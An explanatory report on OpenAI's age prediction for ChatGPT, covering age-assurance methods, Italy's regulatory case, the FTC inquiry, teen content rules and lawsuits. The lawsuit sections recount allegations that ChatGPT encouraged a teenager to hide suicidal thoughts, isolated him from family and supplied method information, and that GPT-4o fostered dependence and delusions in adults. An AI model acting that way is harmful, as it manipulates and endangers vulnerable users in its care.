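# Age prediction in ChatGPT: how OpenAI identifies users under 18

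## What age assurance is and how ChatGPT handled age before

On January 20, 2026, OpenAI began rolling out software that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI calls this method "age prediction" (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). Flagged accounts get extra limits on content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. An adult flagged by mistake can lift the limits by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

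Age prediction is one form of age assurance, the umbrella term for any method of finding out whether an online user is above or below a given age. Researchers and lawmakers use the field's terms loosely. In *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 85 publications on children's age assurance and found "age verification" used for document checks, algorithmic estimates, self-reported birth dates and mere access rules. This loose usage matters because a passport and a typed birth date can both lead to the result "over 18", and the reliability of that result depends on which one was used.

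### Four ways to learn a user's age

The simplest method is to ask users for their age, by having them type a birth date or tick a box, and accept the answer. This self-declared age requires no document or photograph, so it keeps out only people who truthfully give an age below the limit. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out of its comparison of methods because it involves no technical means of identifying minors.

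Age verification, in the strict sense, means confirming age from an official document or another trusted record. The user photographs a passport, driver's license or identity card, often adding a selfie or short video to show that they are present. Alternatively, a bank, phone company or government agency that already knows the user confirms their age. Lueks and colleagues rate the assurance as high because it rests on a reliable document, but the check can still fail if a teenager uses a fake document or a parent's credentials. Whoever inspects a document also usually sees far more than the user's age, and a leak can expose all of that information.

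It also excludes people without identity documents, many of whom are teenagers. Germany, for instance, requires one only from the age of 16. A service that only needs to separate adults from everyone else can accept this, but it will put adults without documents in the children's version. Many people who have documents would rather not show them. In a British poll that Lueks and colleagues cite, large majorities supported age checks in principle, but only 37% would prove their own age to use social media.

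In facial age estimation, the user submits a picture of their face and software estimates their age from it. The method is easier for young people to use because it requires no document. But the estimates are least reliable for teenagers and young adults, the groups that an age limit of 18 has to separate. Lueks and colleagues cite tests by the US standards agency NIST in which even the best algorithms of 2024 missed teenagers' ages by around 3 to 5 years on average. With an error of 3 years, a 17-year-old could be judged to be 14 or 20. Some models are also less accurate for women and people of color, who would then face extra checks more often. Teenagers have reportedly fooled face scans with photographs of older people.

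The remaining method is to infer age from behavior, which OpenAI calls age prediction. Software looks for signs of age in data the service already holds, so the user doesn't have to provide anything new. In ChatGPT's case, these signs include the hours at which someone is active. An older relative can take a camera check for a child but cannot easily supply months of adult-looking history. Age prediction can also run continuously, so it may detect when a child takes over an adult's account.

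Inference needs that history to work, and a new account has little of it. Lueks and colleagues worry that users will open a series of short-lived accounts. They found no clear data on how effective inference is, and they doubt that behavior can reliably separate a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. No one loses access for lack of a document, but an adult whose habits resemble a teenager's may be treated as a teenager without knowing why. The method is also bad for privacy because it gives companies a reason to collect and keep more data about everyone, including adults.

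OpenAI chose to estimate age from users' activity, which requires the least effort from them, but the public seems to mind this more than the inconvenience of the alternatives. In a 2024 Australian survey, two-thirds of adults were comfortable showing an official ID to prove their age, 38% with a face scan or voice print, and about 16% with technology that tracks their online activity to guess their age.

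Lueks and colleagues report that experts suggested inference might work best as a signal that a more precise check is needed. OpenAI's system is fairly close to that, since the prediction sets the default and a selfie can overrule it. The difference is that the selfie check is for adults who want to leave the teen version, and it doesn't identify teenagers in the adult version.

### Missed minors and wrongly flagged adults

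A system that sorts users by age can go wrong in two directions. A missed minor is a user under 18 whom the system treats as an adult (a false negative, in statistical language). A wrongly flagged adult is a user of 18 or over whom the system treats as a minor (a false positive). Suppose a service has 100 users, 10 of them minors, and its software flags 14 accounts:

| | Flagged as under 18 | Treated as adult |
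|---|---|---|
| 10 minors | 8 | 2 missed minors |
| 90 adults | 6 wrongly flagged adults | 84 |

The base rate is the share of all users who are minors, which is 10% in this example. Recall is the share of minors' accounts that the system flags, 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to minors, 8 out of 14, or 57%. So this imaginary system finds most of the minors, but more than four in ten of the people it restricts are adults.

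Any one of these figures can be misleading on its own. Software that flagged nobody would be right about 90 of the 100 users but would find no minors. Precision also depends on the base rate. If 40 of the 100 users were minors, and the software still had 80% recall and wrongly flagged 6 in every 90 adults, it would flag 32 minors and 4 adults, and its precision would rise to 89%. Testing software on a sample with many teenagers will therefore overstate its precision on a service where most users are adults.

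A company can trade one error for the other by changing the confidence threshold for flagging an account. A lower threshold might catch 9 of the 10 minors but also flag 16 adults, which would lower precision to 36%. OpenAI has said that it defaults to the safer experience when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. That should mean that more of the errors affect adults, who have a reason to complain and a way to do it, whereas a missed minor has little reason to report the error.

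### ChatGPT's age rules before 2026

ChatGPT had no way to enforce its age rules in the first months after OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022. The terms of use in force in March 2023 allowed 13- to 17-year-olds to use it with a parent's or guardian's permission. But anyone could sign up without an age check, according to the Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority. The rules have changed little since then. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* set the minimum age at 13, or higher where a country's law requires it, and still require parental permission for users under 18.

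Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, forced the first change. On March 20, 2023, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats. Press reports led the Garante to open an inquiry, and on March 30 it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Most of its complaints concerned privacy, especially the use of personal data to train the models. But in its press release on the order, *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), the Garante also objected that without age verification children could receive answers "absolutely inappropriate to their age".

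In April, the authority set conditions for ChatGPT's return. According to the Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI had to ask for users' ages immediately, submit a plan for age verification by May 31, and have a system running by September 30 to keep out children under 13 and older minors without parental consent.

OpenAI's immediate response was to require new users to enter their birth date and to block sign-up for anyone whose date made them younger than 13. Those between 13 and 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed, and existing users had to make similar declarations. Both the age and the parent's consent were self-reported. The order had called for a stricter interim gate that excluded everyone who declared an age under 18. The Garante still allowed the service to resume, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

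In September 2023, OpenAI told the authority that an outside vendor, Yoti, would run a stricter age check. By November it had settled on three options: a selfie from which Yoti estimated the user's age, a scan of an identity document, or a small temporary charge to a credit card in the user's name. Yoti would send back only a session number and the result. OpenAI put the error of the selfie estimate at 1.79 years. NIST later found a much larger error for teenagers, though the two figures may not cover the same ages.

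Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, noted that OpenAI adopted this system only for users in Italy. Elsewhere, the safeguards for minors depended on users being truthful about their age. In January 2026, OpenAI still described its existing protections as applying to teenagers "who tell us they are under 18 when they sign up".

OpenAI still handles age verification differently in Italy. It deactivates Italian accounts that miss the verification deadline, and users aged 13 to 17 need a parent or guardian to complete the check for them. In late 2025, *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, still named Yoti as OpenAI's checker, but OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* now names Persona for Italian users.

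### How the Italian case ended

The Garante continued its inquiry after ChatGPT's return, and on November 2, 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros for several breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. One breach was the lack of age checks as of March 30, 2023.

On that point, the Garante's argument concerned OpenAI's contract with users, which the company relied on as its legal basis for handling their data when they signed up. Under OpenAI's own terms, a minor's contract needed a parent's involvement. The Garante argued that without any check, OpenAI could not know whether a parent had been involved, and so could not show that the contract was valid. OpenAI replied that its terms did require permission. The Garante answered that a written rule did not replace a way of checking compliance, and that the lack of an agreed European standard for age checks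 did not excuse having no checks. It dropped a separate charge about children's consent to data processing because OpenAI was not relying on consent.

On March 18 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the entire decision for a reason unrelated to age: the wrong regulator had issued it. Under the GDPR, a company that processes data across EU borders normally answers to one lead authority, the regulator in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. The Irish regulator had recognized OpenAI's Dublin-registered subsidiary as that establishment on February 15, 2024, more than eight months before the Italian fine.

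The Garante argued that it still had jurisdiction because the breaches had ended before that date, but the court held that any case without a final decision should have moved to Ireland.

OpenAI had also contested the finding on age checks, but the judge did not need to rule on that argument. The ruling therefore leaves open whether launching ChatGPT without an age check broke EU law. The Garante has removed its decision from its website, temporarily according to the notice there. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap in which a company could launch a product, open an EU office afterwards and leave the first regulator without a case.

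### How many children use chatbots

In March 2026, the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) and found that 67% had used AI chatbots. The share was 77% among 16- and 17-year-olds and 58% among 9- to 12-year-olds, who are all below ChatGPT's minimum age. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* cites the survey as the institute's own.

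ChatGPT was the AI that 40% of all the children said they used most often. The share who use it at all is probably higher, since some may use ChatGPT but prefer another AI. Gizmodo reported a Pew survey from December 2025 in which 59% of US teenagers said they used it. Both surveys measure ChatGPT use among children, but neither gives the share of ChatGPT's users who are children, which is the base rate needed to judge age prediction.

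The census's main findings do not include a separate ChatGPT figure for children under 13, so the 58% does not show how many children got past OpenAI's age limit. ChatGPT also works without an account, as Common Sense Media points out, and a child who uses it that way never reaches the sign-up page that asks for a birth date.

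## The lawsuits and the federal inquiry behind the plan, August to November 2025

On September 16, 2025, OpenAI announced that it was building age prediction. The parents of a 16-year-old had sued the company over their son's death three weeks earlier. Five days before the announcement, a US regulator had announced orders requiring OpenAI and other companies to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. OpenAI's posts about the plan don't mention the lawsuit or the orders, though the plan can reasonably be read as a response to both.

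### What the Raine complaint alleges

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. On August 26 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued three OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. In October they expanded their account in the *First Amended Complaint* (2025), which gives only their side and relies largely on quotations from Adam's chats.

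Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He asked about geometry, Spanish grammar, universities and the rules for teenage drivers. By late fall he was writing to it about his anxiety and then about suicide. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT presented itself as the only confidant who understood him, drew him away from his family, urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from them, and gave him information he used to end his life. The complaint acknowledges that ChatGPT might mention sources of help, but says the chatbot always kept the conversation going.

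The Raines blame OpenAI's design decisions. They say ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm when it first came out. On May 8, 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI replaced that refusal with an instruction to let users feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation". On February 12, 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The complaint says Adam's use then climbed from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing fits the parents' theory, but Adam might also have used ChatGPT more because his condition was worsening for other reasons.

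According to the complaint, OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but the company didn't end the conversations or alert his parents. ChatGPT did refuse requests for copyrighted material, which the Raines take as proof that OpenAI could have blocked these exchanges too. This part of their case doesn't depend on Adam's age, because OpenAI could have stopped the conversations with a user of any age. It would have needed to know he was a minor only to decide whether to contact his parents.

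### The legal theories and OpenAI's answer

The suit makes seven claims. Four concern ChatGPT's design and its lack of warnings, with one strict product liability claim and one negligence claim for each. The fifth alleges unfair business practices under California law. A wrongful death claim seeks compensation for the parents' own loss, and a "survival action" pursues the claims Adam could have brought if he had lived.

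Under strict liability, the Raines must show that the product was defective and that the defect was a substantial factor in Adam's death, but not that OpenAI was careless. The complaint relies on both of California's tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the Raines say no reasonable consumer expects a chatbot to win a minor's trust and then encourage him in a suicidal crisis. The second weighs the design's risks against its benefits. The old refusal rule matters most under this test because it suggests that OpenAI already had a safer design and gave it up.

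The parents claim that OpenAI failed to warn of dangers it knew of or could have known of. Their complaint cites the company's admission that its safeguards can weaken over long conversations. They argue that with a proper warning, they could have monitored Adam's use or prevented it.

The Raines' negligence claim depends on what a reasonably careful company would have done. They say that such a company would have tested GPT-4o more thoroughly, built in hard stops for conversations about suicide, and "included age verification and parental controls". They also want a court to order OpenAI to verify the age of ChatGPT users, require parental consent for minors, and submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor. According to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide*, the suit as first filed already asked for mandatory age verification for all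 users. That is much stricter than the age prediction OpenAI later built.

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, points out that the plaintiffs are applying familiar legal doctrines to a new situation. One difficulty is whether conversation software counts as a product. The complaint calls ChatGPT a "mass-market product and/or product-like software", so a court that rejects the first label can still consider the second. The negligence claims depend less on whether ChatGPT is a product, because they rest on a duty of care toward users.

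OpenAI responded at least indirectly on the day the suit was filed, publishing a post, "Helping people when they need it most", about safeguards it hoped to improve. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) gives the examples of better blocking of content and easier access to emergency services, neither of which depends on a user's age. OpenAI has filed court papers disputing the family's allegations, according to the law-firm article *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*.

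### Where the case stands

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raine case, from several California counties (*Order Re*, 2026). Under coordination, one judge handles the shared pretrial work, but the cases can still have separate trials. OpenAI supported the request and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order also paused all 12 cases until a coordination judge took over. The Raines probably had the most to lose from a delay because they were the first to sue.

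By August 2026, the proceeding was before Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) describes the litigation as against both Microsoft and OpenAI. Lawyers filed four more private suits on October 14 and expected them to join the proceeding, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), which also covers the separate suits by state attorneys general. The proceeding had grown to 33 coordinated cases by December 1, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

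It is still unclear whether OpenAI is legally liable. In late 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### The seven suits of November 2025

On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which represent people suing technology companies, brought seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Their request for coordination, which accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court order, summarizes each one. All seven blame GPT-4o for harms that arose in or after April 2025, and accuse OpenAI of designing it to foster psychological dependence. Only one of them concerns a minor:

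| Person | Age | Alleged harm |
|---|---|---|
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death by suicide |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death by suicide |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 (the request gives both) | Death by suicide |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Death by suicide |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions |

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which published the document, warns that it is a partisan presentation. That warning applies more to the document's account of what caused the harm than to the ages, although the two figures for Enneking show that the ages can also be unreliable.

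Age prediction would not have helped the six adults, because a system that worked correctly would have left them in the adult version of ChatGPT. It could have protected someone like Shamblin, who was 23, only by mistaking him for a teenager. A change for all users, such as the refusal rule that the Raines want OpenAI to restore, might have helped the adults.

Age prediction might have made a difference for Adam Raine and Lacey, but only if the software had flagged their accounts and the teen version had responded differently in a crisis. Adam's early questions about homework and teenage drivers look like useful clues to his age, but whether software would have picked them up soon enough is a guess.

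### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and antitrust agency, announced its inquiry on September 11, 2025. It sent 6(b) orders, named after the section of the FTC Act that authorizes them, to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. These orders let the agency carry out a broad study without pursuing a specific law enforcement action (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). Receiving one therefore doesn't mean that a company is accused of breaking the law.

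The companies must still answer the orders. PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* dates the orders to September 10 and says the companies had 45 days from receiving them to submit their reports. OpenAI's answers were therefore due around the end of October, well after it published its age-prediction plan.

The FTC asked the companies how they measure, test and monitor the possible harm their chatbots do to children and teenagers. It was concerned that chatbots communicate like a friend or confidant, which may lead young users in particular to trust and form relationships with them. The agency also asked what the companies had done to limit use by children and teenagers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). A company that relies on self-declared age has little to report on this. The orders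 also covered advertising and data handling.

Before the agency issued the orders, one of its commissioners, Melissa Holyoak, had already called for a study of how companion chatbots affect children's mental health, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). The Raine suit alone therefore cannot explain regulators' interest in the subject.

### The plan of September 16

OpenAI published two posts about teenagers that day. The first, *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), sets out three principles that Altman says are in conflict.

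The first is privacy. Altman compares conversations with AI to those with a doctor or lawyer and wants the law to give them similar protection, with exceptions for threats to life and other serious dangers. The second is freedom, which he sums up with the internal slogan "Treat our adult users like adults". He thinks adults who ask for flirtatious conversation or help with a fictional story that depicts a suicide should get it, although ChatGPT should not by default give anyone instructions for suicide.

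The third principle is protecting teenagers, for whom OpenAI ranks safety above privacy and freedom. ChatGPT would not flirt with them or discuss suicide or self-harm, even for creative writing. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the user's parents, and would try the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent.

OpenAI has to know which group a user belongs to because the rules for the two groups are so different. Altman plans to estimate age from how people use ChatGPT and to apply the under-18 rules when in doubt. OpenAI might also ask for an identity document "in some cases or countries". Altman admits that this compromises the privacy of adults, for whom OpenAI does not rank safety first, but calls it "a worthy tradeoff".

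The second post, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), is more practical. It describes age prediction as a long-term project and warns that even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle. It repeats the promise about doubtful cases and adds that adults will get ways to prove their age. In the meantime, it describes parental controls as the most reliable tool for families. Those controls were considerably limited because they only help when a parent and teenager link their accounts.

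Neither post includes a launch date for age prediction, an expected error rate, or the level of doubt that would trigger the teen version. Taken literally, the promise would put anyone whose age was at all uncertain in the teen version, including every new user. Its practical effect therefore depends on how much doubt OpenAI requires.

### Did the lawsuits cause the plan?

Neither September 16 post attributes any step to a lawsuit or the FTC. Altman says OpenAI settled on its approach "after talking with experts". In the other post, OpenAI says it had spent the past two weeks expanding its conversations with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers. That period began about a week after the Raines sued, and the "policymakers" could have included people asking about the case, but OpenAI does not specify this.

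The argument that the suit prompted the plan therefore rests on their timing and their overlap. The timing is suggestive. Vaishnavi J (2025) observed in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* that by the end of September, OpenAI had published three posts on teenagers in two weeks. The overlap may be better evidence. The Raines had demanded age verification before OpenAI announced its plan, and both the suit and the plan deal with teenagers who talk to ChatGPT about suicide. A plan that dealt only with sexual content would have much less connection to the case.

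The Raines are sure of the link. Their *First Amended Complaint* says that OpenAI introduced its parental controls hastily because of a public backlash, that its changes since the suit were cosmetic, and that it still had no meaningful age verification. But the parents have an interest in this reading, and the complaint's discussion of these changes cites no internal OpenAI document to support it.

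The FTC's orders probably had less to do with the decision to build the system. Altman wrote on September 16, five days after the orders, that OpenAI was already building it, which left very little time to start such a project. The orders may still have affected when OpenAI announced it, since the company would soon have to tell the agency what it was doing to limit use by minors. The seven November suits came too late to influence the plan, although they may have added to the pressure to carry it out.

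OpenAI also had its own reason to sort users by age, because it wanted to relax the rules for adults. Altman made that case in his September post, and on October 14 he wrote on X that OpenAI would allow "erotica for verified adults" in December as it introduced age-gating more fully. In the same message, which the *First Amended Complaint* reproduces, he said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. This remark is closer to the subject of the lawsuits than anything in the September posts, but he was explaining the earlier restrictions, not the decision to predict age.

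OpenAI also faced pressure over age checks before the Raine case, including Italy's demands in 2023. The suit most likely made OpenAI announce its plan sooner and focus more of it on suicide. The evidence does not show that OpenAI would not have adopted age prediction if the Raines had never sued.

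## The rules written for teenage users, September 2025 to January 2026

Age prediction determines only which set of rules ChatGPT applies to an account. OpenAI published its rules for teenagers in stages: parental controls in September 2025, a policy blueprint in November, principles for the model's behavior in December, and an advertising rule and a list of content limits in January 2026. The content limits and the advertising rule apply to any account that OpenAI treats as under 18. Most of the parental controls work only if a parent has linked accounts with the teenager, so age prediction alone can't turn them on.

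### Parental controls

OpenAI launched the parental controls for all ChatGPT users on September 29, 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that a parent links to a teenager's account by sending an invitation, which takes effect only if the teenager accepts it. Teenagers can also invite a parent. A teenager can end the link later, but OpenAI then notifies the parent.

The parent can set quiet hours, during which the teenager can't use ChatGPT. The parent can also turn off voice mode, image generation and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT save information and use it in later answers. Another setting lets the parent opt out of having OpenAI train its models on the teenager's conversations, which linking the accounts does not do by itself.

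Linking a parent's account to a teenager's automatically reduced the teenager's exposure to graphic content, viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and extreme beauty ideals. The parent could remove these limits, but the teenager could not. OpenAI admitted that someone deliberately trying to get around the limits could succeed.

Parents do not see their children's conversations by default, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). But if OpenAI's software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. It shares only what they need to protect the teenager. OpenAI expected some false alarms but considered them better than not alerting parents. At launch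 it was still working out when to call the police or emergency services if it could not reach a parent.

This is narrower than Altman's promise two weeks earlier, which covered the parents of any suicidal user under 18. OpenAI can use age prediction to estimate that a user is probably a minor, but not to identify the user's parents. It would therefore apply the content limits to a flagged teenager with no linked parent, but probably would not alert the parents. In a case like Adam Raine's, the alerts could reach the parents only if the teenager had agreed to link accounts with them.

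OpenAI developed the controls in consultation with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and with Common Sense Media, among others. Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programs, gave them a fairly cautious endorsement in OpenAI's announcement. He called them "a good starting point" but said they worked best alongside family rules and continuing conversations about AI.

### The Teen Safety Blueprint

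OpenAI released its Teen Safety Blueprint on November 6, the same day that lawyers filed seven more suits against the company. OpenAI's *Introducing the Teen Safety Blueprint* (2025) describes the blueprint as a roadmap for building AI tools responsibly and "a practical starting point for policymakers". The blueprint covers age-appropriate design, product safeguards, and continuing research and evaluation.

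The Blueprint seems to have been aimed mainly at lawmakers. Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) reported that OpenAI hoped they would use it to write safety standards. At the time, more states were considering AI safety laws, and US senators were introducing a bill to ban chatbots for minors. A company that can offer teenagers a safer version has an argument against such a ban, but only if it can tell which users are teenagers. OpenAI said it was already applying the framework to its products, citing the parental controls it had launched and the age prediction it was still building.

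### The Under-18 Principles

OpenAI published more detailed rules on December 18, when it added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The Principles cover users aged 13 to 17. The rest of the Model Spec still applies to teenagers, and the Principles explain how to apply it to them.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments. ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, treat teenagers as teenagers without condescending to them, and be open about what they can expect from it. It should take extra care with suicide and self-harm, sexual or romantic role play, explicit material, drugs and dangerous activities, eating disorders and body image, and requests to keep unsafe behavior secret. On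 these subjects, it should set stricter limits, offer safer alternatives and encourage teenagers to seek help offline. If the danger is imminent, it should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

*OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain* (Knutsson, 2025) gives more detail on what the Principles rule out. With teenagers, the models must avoid immersive romantic role play, first-person expressions of intimacy, and sexual or violent role play even when it is not graphic. They should also avoid advice that would help a teenager hide risky behavior from parents or caregivers. These limits apply even if the user presents the request as fictional, historical or educational.

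If an adult writes, "Pretend you're my boyfriend and we're on our first date," ChatGPT should play the boyfriend, since Altman wants adults who ask for flirtation to get it. It should not write erotica, which OpenAI planned to allow only in a separate adult mode that it has since suspended.

For a teenager, ChatGPT should decline the role, even if the user explains that the date is for a short story. It can word the refusal in its own way, but under the Principles it should avoid scolding and offer something safer. It might offer to talk about how to ask someone out, which would also fit the commitment to offline relationships. According to Knutsson, one of OpenAI's own examples shows the chatbot refusing romantic role play. In a later post supporting a California bill, OpenAI wrote that its rules for young people "prohibit romantic engagement".

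The request is the same in both cases, so only the account's age category changes the answer. If the system misclassified a 15-year-old as an adult, ChatGPT would provide the role play, and if it misclassified a 30-year-old as a minor, ChatGPT would offer dating advice.

A rule in the Model Spec doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. OpenAI describes the Principles as its "intended model behavior". Knutsson cites critics who point out that earlier versions of the Model Spec banned excessive agreeableness, but the models still echoed users in harmful ways. Former safety researchers also explained that OpenAI's older moderation systems reviewed content after the fact, which let harmful conversations continue. That may be why hundreds of flagged messages did not interrupt Adam Raine's chats. OpenAI says its software now checks text, images and audio in real time. Finding out whether the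 protections work requires testing the model itself, as outsiders did between August and October 2026.

### The content limits of January 2026

When the rollout of age prediction began on January 20, 2026, OpenAI named five kinds of content that it would limit on flagged accounts:

- gore and graphic violence
- viral challenges that might lead minors to do something risky or harmful
- role play that is sexual, romantic or violent
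- depictions of self-harm
- material that encourages unhealthy diets, body shaming or extreme ideals of beauty

Four of these closely match the limits that linked accounts had received in September. The fifth, depictions of self-harm, was new and is the closest to the subject of the Raine case. OpenAI presented the five as examples, so the list is probably incomplete. For instance, it doesn't mention drugs, which the Principles cover. OpenAI promised only to "reduce exposure" to such content, so some of it may still get through.

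OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page from late 2026 that describes the newer ChatGPT for Teens, omits depictions of self-harm from the corresponding list but keeps the other four items. That list also consists of examples, so the omission does not show that OpenAI dropped the limit. But parents could not tell from the page whether the limit still existed, and it is probably the one that worried parents would most want to know about.

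A flagged account otherwise stays active, and its owner can still use ChatGPT to study, create things and ask questions. Some differences extend to OpenAI's other products. The company's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, an undated comparison of adult and teen accounts, lists a search filter in the ChatGPT Atlas browser that hides explicit links from teenagers by default. In Sora, OpenAI's video app, adults could not start direct messages with teenagers, and endless scrolling was off by default for teen accounts.

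### No advertising to minors

OpenAI announced its advertising rule on January 16, 2026, four days before the rollout of age prediction. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) said the company would soon start testing ads in the United States for logged-in adults on the free version and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. During the test, it would show no ads on accounts "where the user tells us or we predict that they are under 18".

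The original promise covered only the test, but OpenAI's help page on ads says it still does not show them to accounts it identifies as under 18. It identifies these accounts from their age information or, where available, from age prediction. The comparison of adult and teen accounts says that teenagers "currently" see no ads on any plan, which leaves OpenAI free to change this.

The rule gives OpenAI a financial reason to flag fewer accounts. On the free and Go plans, it can't show ads to adults whom the software wrongly flags, but it may show them to minors the software misses. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it set its threshold to increase ad revenue, and its stated policy of treating doubtful cases as minors would lead it to flag more accounts. An adult who doesn't mind the content limits could stay in the teen version to avoid the ads.

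### Why the rules differ for adults

OpenAI says the content limits for teenagers draw on expert advice and academic research, and account for developmental differences in how teenagers perceive risk, control impulses, respond to their peers and regulate emotions. In its January post, OpenAI cites no studies and does not say which difference supports which limit. Some connections are easy to guess. A viral challenge, for example, appeals to someone who cares what friends think and underestimates the danger.

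The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft of the Principles, supports extra caution in general terms. In OpenAI's December announcement, the association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, encouraged developers to take "a more protective approach for younger users" and said that trusted adults should supervise how young people use AI. His statement does not address where the age limit should be. None of the four traits changes abruptly at 18, and the Principles put 13- and 17-year-olds in the same category.

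One objection to limiting these protections to teenagers is that some adults need them too, as most of the suits filed in November 2025 suggest. If limits on self-harm content might protect a 17-year-old in crisis, they would presumably help a 23-year-old as well.

OpenAI says adults should decide for themselves. According to its January post, separating out teenagers lets the company "treat adults like adults" and allow them to use its tools as they want, "within the bounds of safety". Altman defended this view in October 2025, after criticism of his plan to allow erotica. He said that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025) and compared its approach to the R rating for films, which restricts younger viewers but leaves adults free to choose.

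The comparison works reasonably well for graphic violence but less well for a suicidal crisis, because a film does not respond to its viewer or talk with them for months. OpenAI partly accepts this, since some of its protections cover users of every age. These include break reminders during long sessions, local helplines, and a system that sends conversations showing acute distress to models that OpenAI expects to handle them better. According to Knutsson, the general Model Spec also discourages self-harm, delusions and manic behavior for everyone.

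The disagreement is about which of the remaining teen protections should also apply to adults, and the answer depends on what adults would lose under each one. If the teenage rule against discussing suicide in creative writing applied to everyone, novelists would lose ChatGPT's help with any story that depicts suicide. A rule that applied only to adults in real crisis would restrict writers much less, but ChatGPT would then have to distinguish a novelist from a suicidal person who presents a plan as fiction. OpenAI avoids the need for that judgment with teenagers by instructing the model to refuse in both cases.

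## The January 2026 rollout: how the model estimates that a user is under 18

A 15-year-old who signed up with a false birth date gets the teen rules only if OpenAI finds out. On January 20, 2026, OpenAI began using software to look for such users on what it calls ChatGPT's consumer plans, which presumably exclude accounts that companies and schools manage. It expected to start in the EU some weeks later.

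### The signals

In its announcement, OpenAI named four signals: how long an account has existed, the times of day when its owner is usually active, usage patterns over time, and the age the user stated. It gave these as examples and did not explain how any of them indicates age, though some of the connections are easy to guess. A high school student is less likely than an office worker to be using ChatGPT at 11 on a Tuesday morning, and may use it much less during the summer.

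An account's age is probably a weak clue by itself. Someone who had just turned 13 when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 will not turn 18 until late 2027, so even an account opened in ChatGPT's first week could still belong to a minor. But an older account gives the software more history to analyze.

As of late 2026, OpenAI's help page on age prediction lists slightly different examples: the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how and when they use the account, and how long it has existed. Stated age is no longer among the examples, although OpenAI warns that a prediction can put someone in the teen version even if they gave an adult birth date.

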